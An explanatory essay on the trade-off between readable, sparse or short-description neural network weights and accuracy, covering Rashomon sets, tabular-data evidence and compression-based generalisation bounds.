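# Simple, readable weights and accurate neural networks: whether one can have both

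## What it means for a network's weights to be simple, readable and accurate

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by doing arithmetic with a long list of numbers called weights. Engineers design the arithmetic and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

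A trained network's weights often work very well, but almost nobody can read them. Perhaps a network could have weights simple enough for a person to read and still do well on new data. If not, its builders have to give up some readability or some accuracy, and it isn't clear how much of either. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as simple, readable and accurate.

### Weights, training and test accuracy

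A network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a bias (another adjustable number, which also counts as a weight), and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule is relu, short for "rectified linear unit", which keeps the total if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the layer before it. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* writes the whole network as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output and θ all the weights.

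Even a network that is tiny by current standards can have about 200,000 weights. One example, from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, is trained to recognise the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten-digit images with 784 pixels each. It has two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 200 units each, followed by ten output units, one per digit. The first hidden layer has 157,000 weights, the second has 40,200 and the output layer has 2,010, for a total of 199,210.

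Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gave high probability to the words that came next. Each step calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then changes all the weights slightly in those directions. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

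A big enough network can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so a low loss is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training and measure test accuracy, the share of these that the network gets right. For language models, they usually report the loss on held-back text instead. Doing well on held-back examples is called test generalisation.

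Held-back examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so a network that does well on them may still do badly on data of a different kind (poor out-of-distribution generalisation). For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. One model's task was to close a list with one bracket or, for a list inside a list, with two. By reading its weights, they found that it tracked the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so a long enough nested list should cause an error. Such lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary networks of similar ability, and a good score on lists of the usual length would not have revealed the problem.

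### One function, many sets of weights

The smallest useful example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it.

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
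| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network is easy to read. The unit h1 counts the ones, and h2 turns on only when there are two, in which case the output subtracts 2 from the count. The seven nonzero weights are all small whole numbers.

Multiplying the weights into h1 by 3.7 and dividing the weight out of it by 3.7 leaves every output unchanged, because relu(3.7z) equals 3.7 × relu(z). *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) shows that this works for any relu unit and any positive factor. Reordering the units within a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. The paper's term for two networks that give the same output on every input is "functionally equivalent".

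Next, add two units that cancel each other. Let h3 be any unit at all, let h4 have exactly twice its incoming weights, and give h4 an outgoing weight of minus half. The network now looks like this:

| Unit | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Bias | Weight to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.27027… |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h3 | 0.6 | −1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| h4 | 1.2 | −2.6 | 1.6 | −0.9 |

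The network still computes XOR perfectly, but someone who has only this table sees fifteen nonzero numbers and no hint that the network counts ones. With patience they might notice that the rows for h3 and h4 are proportional, though they wouldn't spot such a pattern among 199,210 weights.

The same holds for networks trained on real data. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained networks with 1,024 hidden relu units on MNIST, then rewrote them by rescaling units, inserting useless ones, and splitting one unit into two copies with half the outgoing weight each. These changes keep the function exactly the same, so test error did not rise. In a separate experiment, they changed the weights until the hidden-layer values for 1,024 training images, laid out as a picture, resembled two elephants, while the network still gave every training image the same label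 as before. When they added random noise to the weights, the rewritten networks generally got worse faster than the originals. That is a reason to prefer a lean network, but an ordinary accuracy test does not measure this difference.

A network's accuracy depends on the function it computes, whereas its readability depends on how the weights express that function. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal theory on this split, with the slogan "Model = Semantics + Syntax". The aim is to keep the function fixed and find the form of it that a person can best understand. An unreadable network is therefore no evidence that its function lacks a readable form.

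Different functions can also be equally accurate, which gives more freedom. For example, y = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1), the absolute difference between the inputs, also gets all four rows of XOR right, with only six nonzero weights. When both inputs are 0.5, though, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. If the test data contain only zeros and ones, the two are equally accurate on the test, and whoever wants readable weights may pick whichever function is easier to write clearly.

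The question is whether at least one function that generalises well has a readable form of practical size. Size matters because a table listing the right answer for every possible input can be read row by row, but for images of 784 pixels it would need 2^784 rows, even if each pixel were only black or white.

### Three measures of simplicity

"Simple" can mean that few weights are nonzero. This count is written L0, and a network with a low L0 relative to its size is weight-sparse. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. (Activation sparsity is a different property: few units are active on any one input, however many weights there are.)

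It can also mean a short description length, the number of bits it takes to write the network down under some fixed code. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses a code that stores each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than 1117/50,000, even though 1/10 is the larger number. Or it can mean that a person can read the weights and say correctly what the network does. Most of the literature uses the word "interpretable" for this.

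Sparse networks tend to have short descriptions, and people often treat the two properties as one, but a network can be sparse and still have a long description. Rescaling h1 in the XOR network left L0 at seven but turned 1 into 37/10, which takes ten binary digits for numerator and denominator where 1/1 takes two. Abudy and colleagues point out that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight. It would be as sparse as a network can be, but its description would be enormous.

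The reverse case exists too, and Li and colleagues built it. They fixed a random starting point for all 199,210 weights of their digit network, along with a random matrix P, and let training adjust only 750 numbers:

$$\text{weights} = \text{random start} + P \times (750 \text{ numbers})$$

The 750 numbers were enough to reach 90% of the normally trained network's performance, which is a low bar on MNIST. Storing the network takes only those numbers and two seeds from which a computer can regenerate the random parts, about 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793. Although this description is short, hardly any weight is exactly zero, and each is a random number plus a random mixture of the 750 numbers, so nobody could interpret the weights.

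Sparsity does not guarantee readability either. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, removed weights step by step from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and retrained it after each step. Accuracy held until about a sixth of the weights were left. The number of units that matched concepts people recognise, such as a texture or an object, stayed about the same, though it should have risen if the surplus weights had only been hiding a clear structure. This evidence is limited, because the measure covers only single units and a sixth of ResNet-50 is still millions of weights. Much sparser networks may well be more readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in very sparse language models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary ones.

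Readability is the hardest of the three to define. One old proposal is simulatability, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes as the strictest sense of transparency, in which a person can contemplate the whole model at once. By that standard, a huge list of rules can be worse than a compact neural network. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about what a formula outputs. But someone could pass such a test on the scrambled XOR network by working through the arithmetic by hand, without noticing that it computes XOR. Size also makes a model unreadable long before the arithmetic becomes too hard. Published weights describe a model completely, but a language model with seven billion weights, small for 2026, takes 28 billion bits at four bits per weight. According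 to *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), that is far more than anyone could read in a year without sleep.

Shortness is therefore necessary but not sufficient. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes this point about its own method, which looks for short descriptions of the weights that matter on a given input. It says the goal is a short description of the computation, and that a short description of the weights is only a proxy for this.

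The account also has to be faithful, meaning that it matches how the network produces its outputs, including on inputs nobody used to develop the account. The bracket-counting explanation passed a test of this kind when it predicted the network's failure on long lists. Finding a faithful account can be hard even for a small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, then tested every possible circuit, or subset of units and connections that might perform the computation. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Most of these interpretations contradict one another, and choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one answer.

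### A trade-off at equal what?

Whether readability trades off against accuracy depends on what one holds fixed. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found a different answer for each choice.

They measured readability by circuit size. For each of 20 small Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they removed as many units as they could while the model still did the task, then counted the remaining connections. They removed (or "ablated") a unit by freezing it at its average value.

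The claim that sparse models are "just as good" as dense ones (models with nearly all weights nonzero) can be true or badly misleading, depending on what the comparison holds equal. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the loss worse. At equal accuracy, sparsity looks clearly better, because a sparse model had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss. But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability, so at equal compute the sparse model would be far less capable.

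One can plot each trained model as a point, with accuracy on one axis and readability on the other. The frontier is the outer edge of these points, the best readability anyone can get at each level of accuracy with a given method and budget. Making the weights sparser at a fixed network size moves a model along the frontier, while enlarging the network moves the frontier itself. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its loss and its circuits improved.

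In any such chart, circuit size is a proxy for readability, as they acknowledge. The measured frontier also reflects only what one training method found, and a better method could push it outward. The curve can therefore show that a certain combination is possible, but it cannot rule out better ones.

Researchers disagree widely about how accurate a readable network can be. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of language models designed to be readable, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe a history of severe trade-offs and recent work that, in their view, has overcome them. Three views underlie the disagreement. The first is that when many models solve a task about equally well, one of them is usually simple, so a thorough enough search will find a network that is both accurate and readable. The second is that simplicity itself causes good generalisation,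 an idea supported by mathematical bounds that tie test error to description length. The third and most pessimistic is that readable structure must reduce accuracy or require more compute, because networks owe part of their efficiency to superposition, in which features share units so that a network can store more features than it has units.

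## The view that an accurate simple model usually exists

The idea that accuracy and simplicity conflict is older than today's neural networks. The statistician Leo Breiman put it forward in a 2001 essay about two cultures in his field. Some researchers fitted a simple formula for how their data arose. Others used whatever predicted best, such as Breiman's own random forests, which pool the answers of many decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the input). Breiman sided with the second group, but he thought they had to give up simplicity. He called this the Occam dilemma and wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

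Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks Breiman was wrong that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and that his own essay contains the reason. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) starts from his observation that many quite different models often predict a data set about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Breiman saw it as a problem for statisticians, because a good fit can't show which of several formulas is the true one. Rudin argues that if a data set has many different good models, some of them are probably simple, so a strong Rashomon effect and a conflict between accuracy and simplicity shouldn't occur together.

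Rudin suspects that Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because he had only very limited simple models in mind. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but his trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that adds one question at a time and never checks whether a different tree would have been better overall. The B therefore applies to CART's trees, and CART may have missed better ones. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple, including carefully optimised trees and generalised additive models, which use a separate curve to convert each input into a score and then add up the scores.

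Bruce Hoadley, one of Breiman's commentators, had seen the same thing while designing credit scores at the company Fair Isaac. He found that models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on test data, and that his additive scorecard slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

### The Rashomon set and the existence theorem

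Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the intuition into a theorem. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Write L̂(f) for the average loss of model f on the training data and f̂ for the model with the lowest loss. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

$$R(F, \theta) = \{ f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

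If the best tree gets 20% of the training examples wrong and the margin θ is 0.05, the Rashomon set contains every tree that gets at most 25% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is in the set. The set and the ratio both depend on the data, the class, the loss and the margin, so "this problem has a large Rashomon set" means little unless all four are specified.

The theorem compares a large class of models, F2, with a simpler class, F1, inside it. For example, F2 could be all linear models and F1 the scoring systems that use only a few whole-number weights. The theorem also uses a distance between functions, which is small when two models give nearly the same outputs.

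1. Assume that simple models are spread densely: every model in the Rashomon set of F2 has a simple model within distance δ.
2. Assume that the loss is smooth: moving a distance δ through the class changes the loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K.
3. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, meaning some model together with everything within δ of it.
4. The model at the centre has a simple neighbour within δ. That neighbour lies in the ball, so it lies in the Rashomon set and is accurate too.
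5. If the set has room for B such balls without overlap, each contains a different simple model, so there are at least B of them.

The theorem also bounds the gap between these simple models' training and test loss, and the bound depends only on the complexity of F1.

The argument depends mostly on the density assumption. Suppose K is 1, δ is 0.02 and θ is 0.05. Any model within 0.03 of the best loss, including the best model itself, is then the centre of a ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set. So if there is a simple model within δ of every good model, at least one accurate simple model exists even when the Rashomon set is fairly small. A larger set contains more of them, and the simple models can be spread more coarsely. But someone still has to show that a class of models simple enough to read comes near the good models.

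Semenova and colleagues also prove a version that relies on the set of good models being large. Suppose the simple class is a random sample from a class of 100,000 models, of which 1% are good. A sample of 526 will miss all the good ones only about once in 200 tries. They admit that nobody chooses a simple class this way, and the ratios they measured are far too small for this result to help. Among decision trees of depth seven, the ratios they call large are around 10^-37 or 10^-38 percent. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four on 20 yes-or-no inputs. If those shallow trees were random picks from the deeper ones, we would expect essentially none of them to be accurate. Yet accurate shallow trees do turn up on real data, so shallow trees must lie much closer to the good models than random picks would.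 That is some evidence for the density assumption on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a spreadsheet), but not on other kinds of data.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the simple model, and usually one can't check beforehand that its assumptions hold. Finding a single optimal decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but in practice the search has become much easier. Heile and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers nearly the whole Rashomon set of small decision trees, and the work per tree grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For neural networks, according to *VAR* (2025), researchers have only incomplete samples of the set.

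### Why noisy outcomes help simple models

The existence argument does not explain why so many data sets would have large Rashomon sets. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes randomness in the outcomes as a reason. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one loses a job, and no model based on their records can predict the difference.

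Noise can bring more models into the set. Suppose the best model gets 5% of cases wrong, a simpler one gets 12% wrong, and the margin is five percentage points. The simpler model is outside the set. If noise flips each label with probability 20%, an error rate of e becomes 0.8e + 0.2(1 − e), so the two models now get 23% and 27.2% wrong. The gap has shrunk from 7 points to 4.2, which puts the simpler model in the set even though it hasn't improved.

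Semenova and colleagues make a longer argument that runs through the choices of the person who trains the model. Noise makes the loss vary more from one example to the next. That makes training loss a worse guide to test loss, as in their bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − ε for all models in the true Rashomon set (the set defined by loss on the whole population):

$$L(f) - \hat{L}(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\varepsilon}}$$

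Here L(f) is the loss on the whole population, n the number of training examples, |R| the number of models in the set and σ² the largest variance of the loss among them. An analyst who sees a model do well in training and badly on held-out data will switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. Good models tend to make up a larger share of a simpler class, because extra complexity adds bad models faster than good ones. When a large share of the models are good, some of the good ones may be simpler still.

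They tested parts of this path separately. On 12 data sets, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels and counted all the good trees of depth four, and on average the count rose with the noise. On four data sets, the tree depth that did best on held-out data fell as they added noise. Across 19 data sets, the share of good models shrank as the model class became more complex. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these rather than on tight theory.

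The bound also depends on the sample size n, which matters a great deal for neural networks. If the noise and the number of good models stay the same, a hundred times as much data makes the square-root term ten times smaller. With enough data, an analyst has little reason to switch to a simpler class of models, however noisy the outcomes are.

### The evidence from tabular data

The best-known test uses a credit data set that FICO, as Hoadley's company was later called, released for a 2018 competition. The task is to use 23 features of a borrower's credit history to predict whether they will default. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven methods on this task.

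| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% |
| Random forest | 69.7% |

Each figure is an average over ten test splits, with an uncertainty of about two points, so most of these differences are too small to be meaningful. The additive risk model at the top is readable. A decision tree with only seven leaves (end points) also reached about 72%, and an optimiser found it in 8.1 seconds. Rudin recalled in an earlier essay that the competition's organisers had asked entrants to build an unreadable model and then explain it, because they did not expect a readable one to do as well.

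*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Human experts designed COMPAS, so this result doesn't show that three rules match the best that machine learning can do. However, Rudin cites other studies of reoffending in which standard machine learning methods and readable ones performed about equally well.

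In another project, on electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Accuracy improved more when people could read the models, because they could then notice errors in the data and fix them.

The broadest evidence comes from the 2019 study, in which Semenova and colleagues ran five standard algorithms on 38 public data sets, most with 15 to 25 features. Wherever the estimated Rashomon ratio was large, all five algorithms had training accuracies within about five percentage points of one another, and their test accuracies were close to their training accuracies. Five points is a wide margin, since for a model with a 10% error rate it would mean 50% more errors. The differences in the FICO results are smaller.

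Since measuring a Rashomon set takes a lot of computation, they propose a rule of thumb: run several different algorithms, and if they score about the same, the set may well be large and a search for a simple model worthwhile. They found no data set with a large set on which the algorithms' scores differed widely, so widely different scores are decent evidence against a large set. Similar scores are only a hint of a large set, because some data sets had similar scores and a small set (perhaps because correlated features distorted the measurement). The algorithms might also score about the same because they all found much the same model, which one can check by counting the examples on which their predictions differ. If logistic regression or a small tree is among the top scorers, no further search is needed.

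Nearly all these comparisons come from Rudin and close collaborators, who have a view to defend. They do point out that other researchers had to compile a special collection of hard tabular data sets because algorithms so seldom differ on the usual ones. That collection also shows that exceptions exist. But for small, noisy tables with meaningful columns, the case against Breiman's dilemma is strong.

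### Images and text

Rudin concedes that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those fields. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so its label isn't random, and the argument that noise leads to simpler models doesn't apply. Rudin and colleagues add that it's easy to construct cases with tiny Rashomon sets by having a complicated function generate the labels without noise. They also give an exception, the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are noiseless but have classes so far apart that almost any method can separate them.

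Raw inputs are a further obstacle. A model that uses five columns of a credit record is easy to follow because a column such as "number of recent inquiries" already means something, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. A tree of depth seven would test no more than seven of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and even if it were accurate, nobody would learn much from knowing which seven. Rudin accepts this in the 2018 essay, writing that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense."

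Text fits the noise explanation less well. Sorting articles by topic is close to noiseless, but predicting the next word is noisy by Rudin's definition, because the outcome is random given the input. Many different words can follow "She put the keys on the", for example. Large networks dominate there anyway, so noisy outcomes alone don't make simple models competitive. A likely reason is the amount of data. Developers train language models on a trillion or more fragments of text, and with that much data, noise is little reason to choose a smaller model.

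Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when the goal is to explain an existing network rather than to find a new readable model, even on tabular data. The network's outputs become the labels, and because they are noiseless outputs of a complicated function, a simple model will usually miss some of them. Someone who fits a new model to the original noisy data can choose from the whole Rashomon set.

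Defenders of this view respond to the case of images by changing what the model must make readable. Rudin points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of stored examples and were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

The company Guide Labs has tried something similar for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. A module near its output expresses predictions partly through named concepts, from a library of more than 33,000. The paper reports average benchmark scores within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is good evidence that a language model can include a readable component without ruining its performance. However, the concept module holds only 4% of the weights,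 and it doesn't make the large network that holds the rest any easier to read. A person can see which concepts contributed to an output, but can't tell from the weights how the network arrived at those concepts.

### Does the theorem apply to network weights?

The theorem can formally apply to neural networks, because it is about functions, and Semenova and colleagues list neural networks with a fixed number of hidden layers as one possible class. F2 could be all functions that such networks compute, and F1 those that have a version with readable weights. But the density assumption would then require every good network to have a readable one close by, and none of these papers shows this for image or language networks.

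General results about approximation don't establish that an accurate simple model usually exists. Semenova and colleagues list one such result for models that divide the input space into N boxes and give a constant answer in each. With d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many boxes. That is about a million times as many for 20 inputs, and 2^784 times as many for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Real tasks can be far easier than this worst case, as the credit data show, but establishing that a particular task is easier takes evidence from that task.

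Training networks from different random starts gives good weights again and again, but many of those settings may compute the same function, as with the rescaled XOR network. Repeated success therefore doesn't prove that networks have enormous Rashomon sets. Semenova and colleagues warn that such redundancy can inflate or deflate a Rashomon set measured in weights, and they suggest counting distinct patterns of predictions instead. The theorem's guarantee of B simple models counts only balls that don't overlap, so extra copies of the same function don't add to the count.

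Even networks that are truly different may differ only slightly. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image data sets, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often left fewer networks in the Rashomon set than changing the order of the training data, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. The number of good networks is therefore a poor guide to their variety, which the existence argument depends on. Because all the networks in a pool had the same architecture and the training did not favour simple weights, this kind of sampling would be unlikely to find a sparse, readable network even if the set contained one.

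Finally, the theorem covers only functions, not how a network stores them. Training might find the simple function that the theorem guarantees and still store it in a form as unreadable as the scrambled XOR table.

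## The view that simple networks generalise better because they are simple

The existence argument does not explain why training would arrive at a simple function, or why a simple one would do better on new data than a complicated one that fits equally well. Proponents of a bolder view fill that gap by claiming that networks generalise because they are simple. This is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For neural networks, it rests on a bound that relates test error to description length.

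### The description-length bound

If someone chooses a network before seeing the training data, its error rate on the n training examples is an estimate of its true error rate, meaning its rate on all data from the same source, much as an opinion poll is an estimate of the opinion of a whole population. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the true rate is more than ε above the training rate is at most e^(−2nε²).

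Training chooses the network after seeing the data, though, and with enough networks to choose from, some will fit the examples by luck. This is where description length comes in. At most 2^K networks have a description of K bits, so the chance that any of them looks better than it is by more than ε is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2^K × e^(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to a small number d and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − d:

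$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}$$

"Test error" here means the error rate on all data from the source. The same formula works for descriptions of different lengths, provided no description is the beginning of another. A K-bit network then gets a share of d/2^K of the allowed failure probability, and the shares add up to at most d. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which applies the argument to AI agents that do machine-learning research, states the main condition, which is that the set of descriptions and the rule for turning each one into a model must be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

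With 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST's training set, and d = 0.05, the square-root term comes out as follows.

| Description of the network | Bits (K) | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 weights at 16 bits each | 800,000 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 nonzero weights at 20 bits each | 20,000 | 0.34 |
| The same 1,000 weights, with a better code for their positions | about 11,000 | 0.25 |
| About 21 nonzero weights at 20 bits each | 428 | 0.05 |

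The first figure is useless, since an error rate can't exceed 1. In the second row, each nonzero weight takes 16 bits for its position among the 50,000 and 4 bits for its value. Describing all the positions together takes only about 7 bits per weight, which tightens the bound from 0.34 to 0.25 without changing the network. That is still weak, since ordinary networks get only about 2% of new MNIST digits wrong. For a network with no training errors, a sharper version of the bound drops the square root and the factor of 2, so test error is at most (K ln 2 + ln(1/d))/n, which lowers the second row's 0.34 to 0.23.

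The bound guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the network has a short description. A long description doesn't imply a large gap, because a shorter one may exist that nobody has found. The bound also guarantees nothing about data from a different source than the training data.

### What compression bounds achieve for large networks

Progress has mostly come from finding shorter descriptions of networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) produced the first guarantees of an error rate below 100% for networks of practical size, by compressing them after training. These guarantees were far from tight; for an image classifier with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, a sharp bound would have needed a description of about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size the compression achieved. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) recounts that later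 work combined the random-subspace method of Li and colleagues with rounding the remaining numbers to a few bits. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) argued that compression alone is enough to explain many of the ways networks generalise.

The best current bounds for large language models come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. They describe a network by a recipe for training it again:

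1. A "student" network, starting from an agreed random state, generates numbered candidate batches of training text, using a known random seed.
2. A "teacher" network, which has learned from real data, accepts one candidate. The acceptance rule makes the accepted batches look like samples from the teacher.
3. The code records only the number of the accepted batch. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

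Anyone with the list of numbers can rebuild the student exactly, without the teacher or the real data. A batch takes few bits to encode when the student and teacher make nearly the same predictions, so the length of the list depends on how much the student learns, not on how many weights it has.

For language models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, the list comes to around one bit per weight. The previous best bounds, from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), used four. Language models need a different bound, because their loss can exceed 1. If C is the description length per training token, times ln 2, and V is the number of different tokens, the gap is at most roughly

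$$C \ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt{2})\sqrt{C}$$

where Σ measures how much the loss varies. With 50,000 different tokens, one bit per weight makes this about 0.64 plus the part that depends on Σ, against about 2.0 at four bits. Guessing all tokens with equal probability gives a loss of about 10.8 in the same units. These are meaningful guarantees, though still loose.

Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller models with the same loss. When training data grew in proportion to model size, larger models needed fewer bits per weight, which made the guarantee tighter. A network with a huge number of weights can therefore compute a fairly simple function. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the larger models' advantage may come from the extra computing power used to decode them. The code also describes the student, not the teacher, so it covers an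 ordinary network only through a student that imitates it.

*Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, argues that a bound can be tight for the wrong reason. Modern networks often have almost no training error, while their compressed versions have much more, so a bound on the compressed version may mostly measure the quality of the compression. In the paper's tests of the 2022 bounds, the complexity term also barely changed as the training set grew.

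Comparing many networks gives more direct evidence. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying depth, batch size, weight penalties and other settings. To estimate each network's description length, they divided its training data into 40 blocks and measured the loss on each block, meaning how badly a network trained on the earlier blocks predicted that block's labels. They then added these losses and subtracted the final network's loss on all the training data. This estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, whereas the correlation for an existing estimate of the information in the weights was at most 0.25.

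This is weaker evidence for the simplicity view than it looks. Predicting a block before training on it is already a test on unseen data, so the measure partly tests generalisation and would show some correlation with it whatever the cause. Yang and colleagues have a useful way to estimate the generalisation gap without a separate test set. Testing whether simplicity causes good generalisation would require changing the pressure towards simplicity and measuring whether generalisation changes too.

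### Training for a short description

Abudy and colleagues did this with six small artificial languages. For each language, they had a "golden" network that predicts the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read one symbol at a time and carry information forward. Because such a network can solve each task perfectly, any failure must come from the training.

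Abudy and colleagues compared three penalties, each added to the training loss. L1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values, L2 is the sum of their squares, and the description-length penalty is the number of bits needed to write down the network. Gradient training can't minimise a bit count, because it changes in jumps, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. They included a golden network in the starting population and let the algorithm change both the weights and the wiring. The table shows how far the selected network's test loss was from the theoretical optimum.

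| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's (aaabbb) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| The same with a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched brackets of one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched brackets of two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums, such as ((1+1)+1) | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
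| Toy English ("dogs think that dogs sleep") | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

Description length did best on every language. Some of the other results are worse than they appear. The L1 network in the first row gave zero probability to a symbol that did occur, which makes the true loss infinite, and its 0.2% comes from replacing zeros with a tiny number. (The description-length network for toy English had the same fault.)

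The algorithm could have kept the golden network in every case, but with L1 and L2 it selected other networks. These fitted the training strings better than the true probabilities do, a sign that they had memorised chance patterns in those strings. The result was similar when Abudy and colleagues filled the whole starting population with golden networks and allowed only the weights to change. On toy English, the test gap was 0.8% with the description-length penalty, 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with L2.

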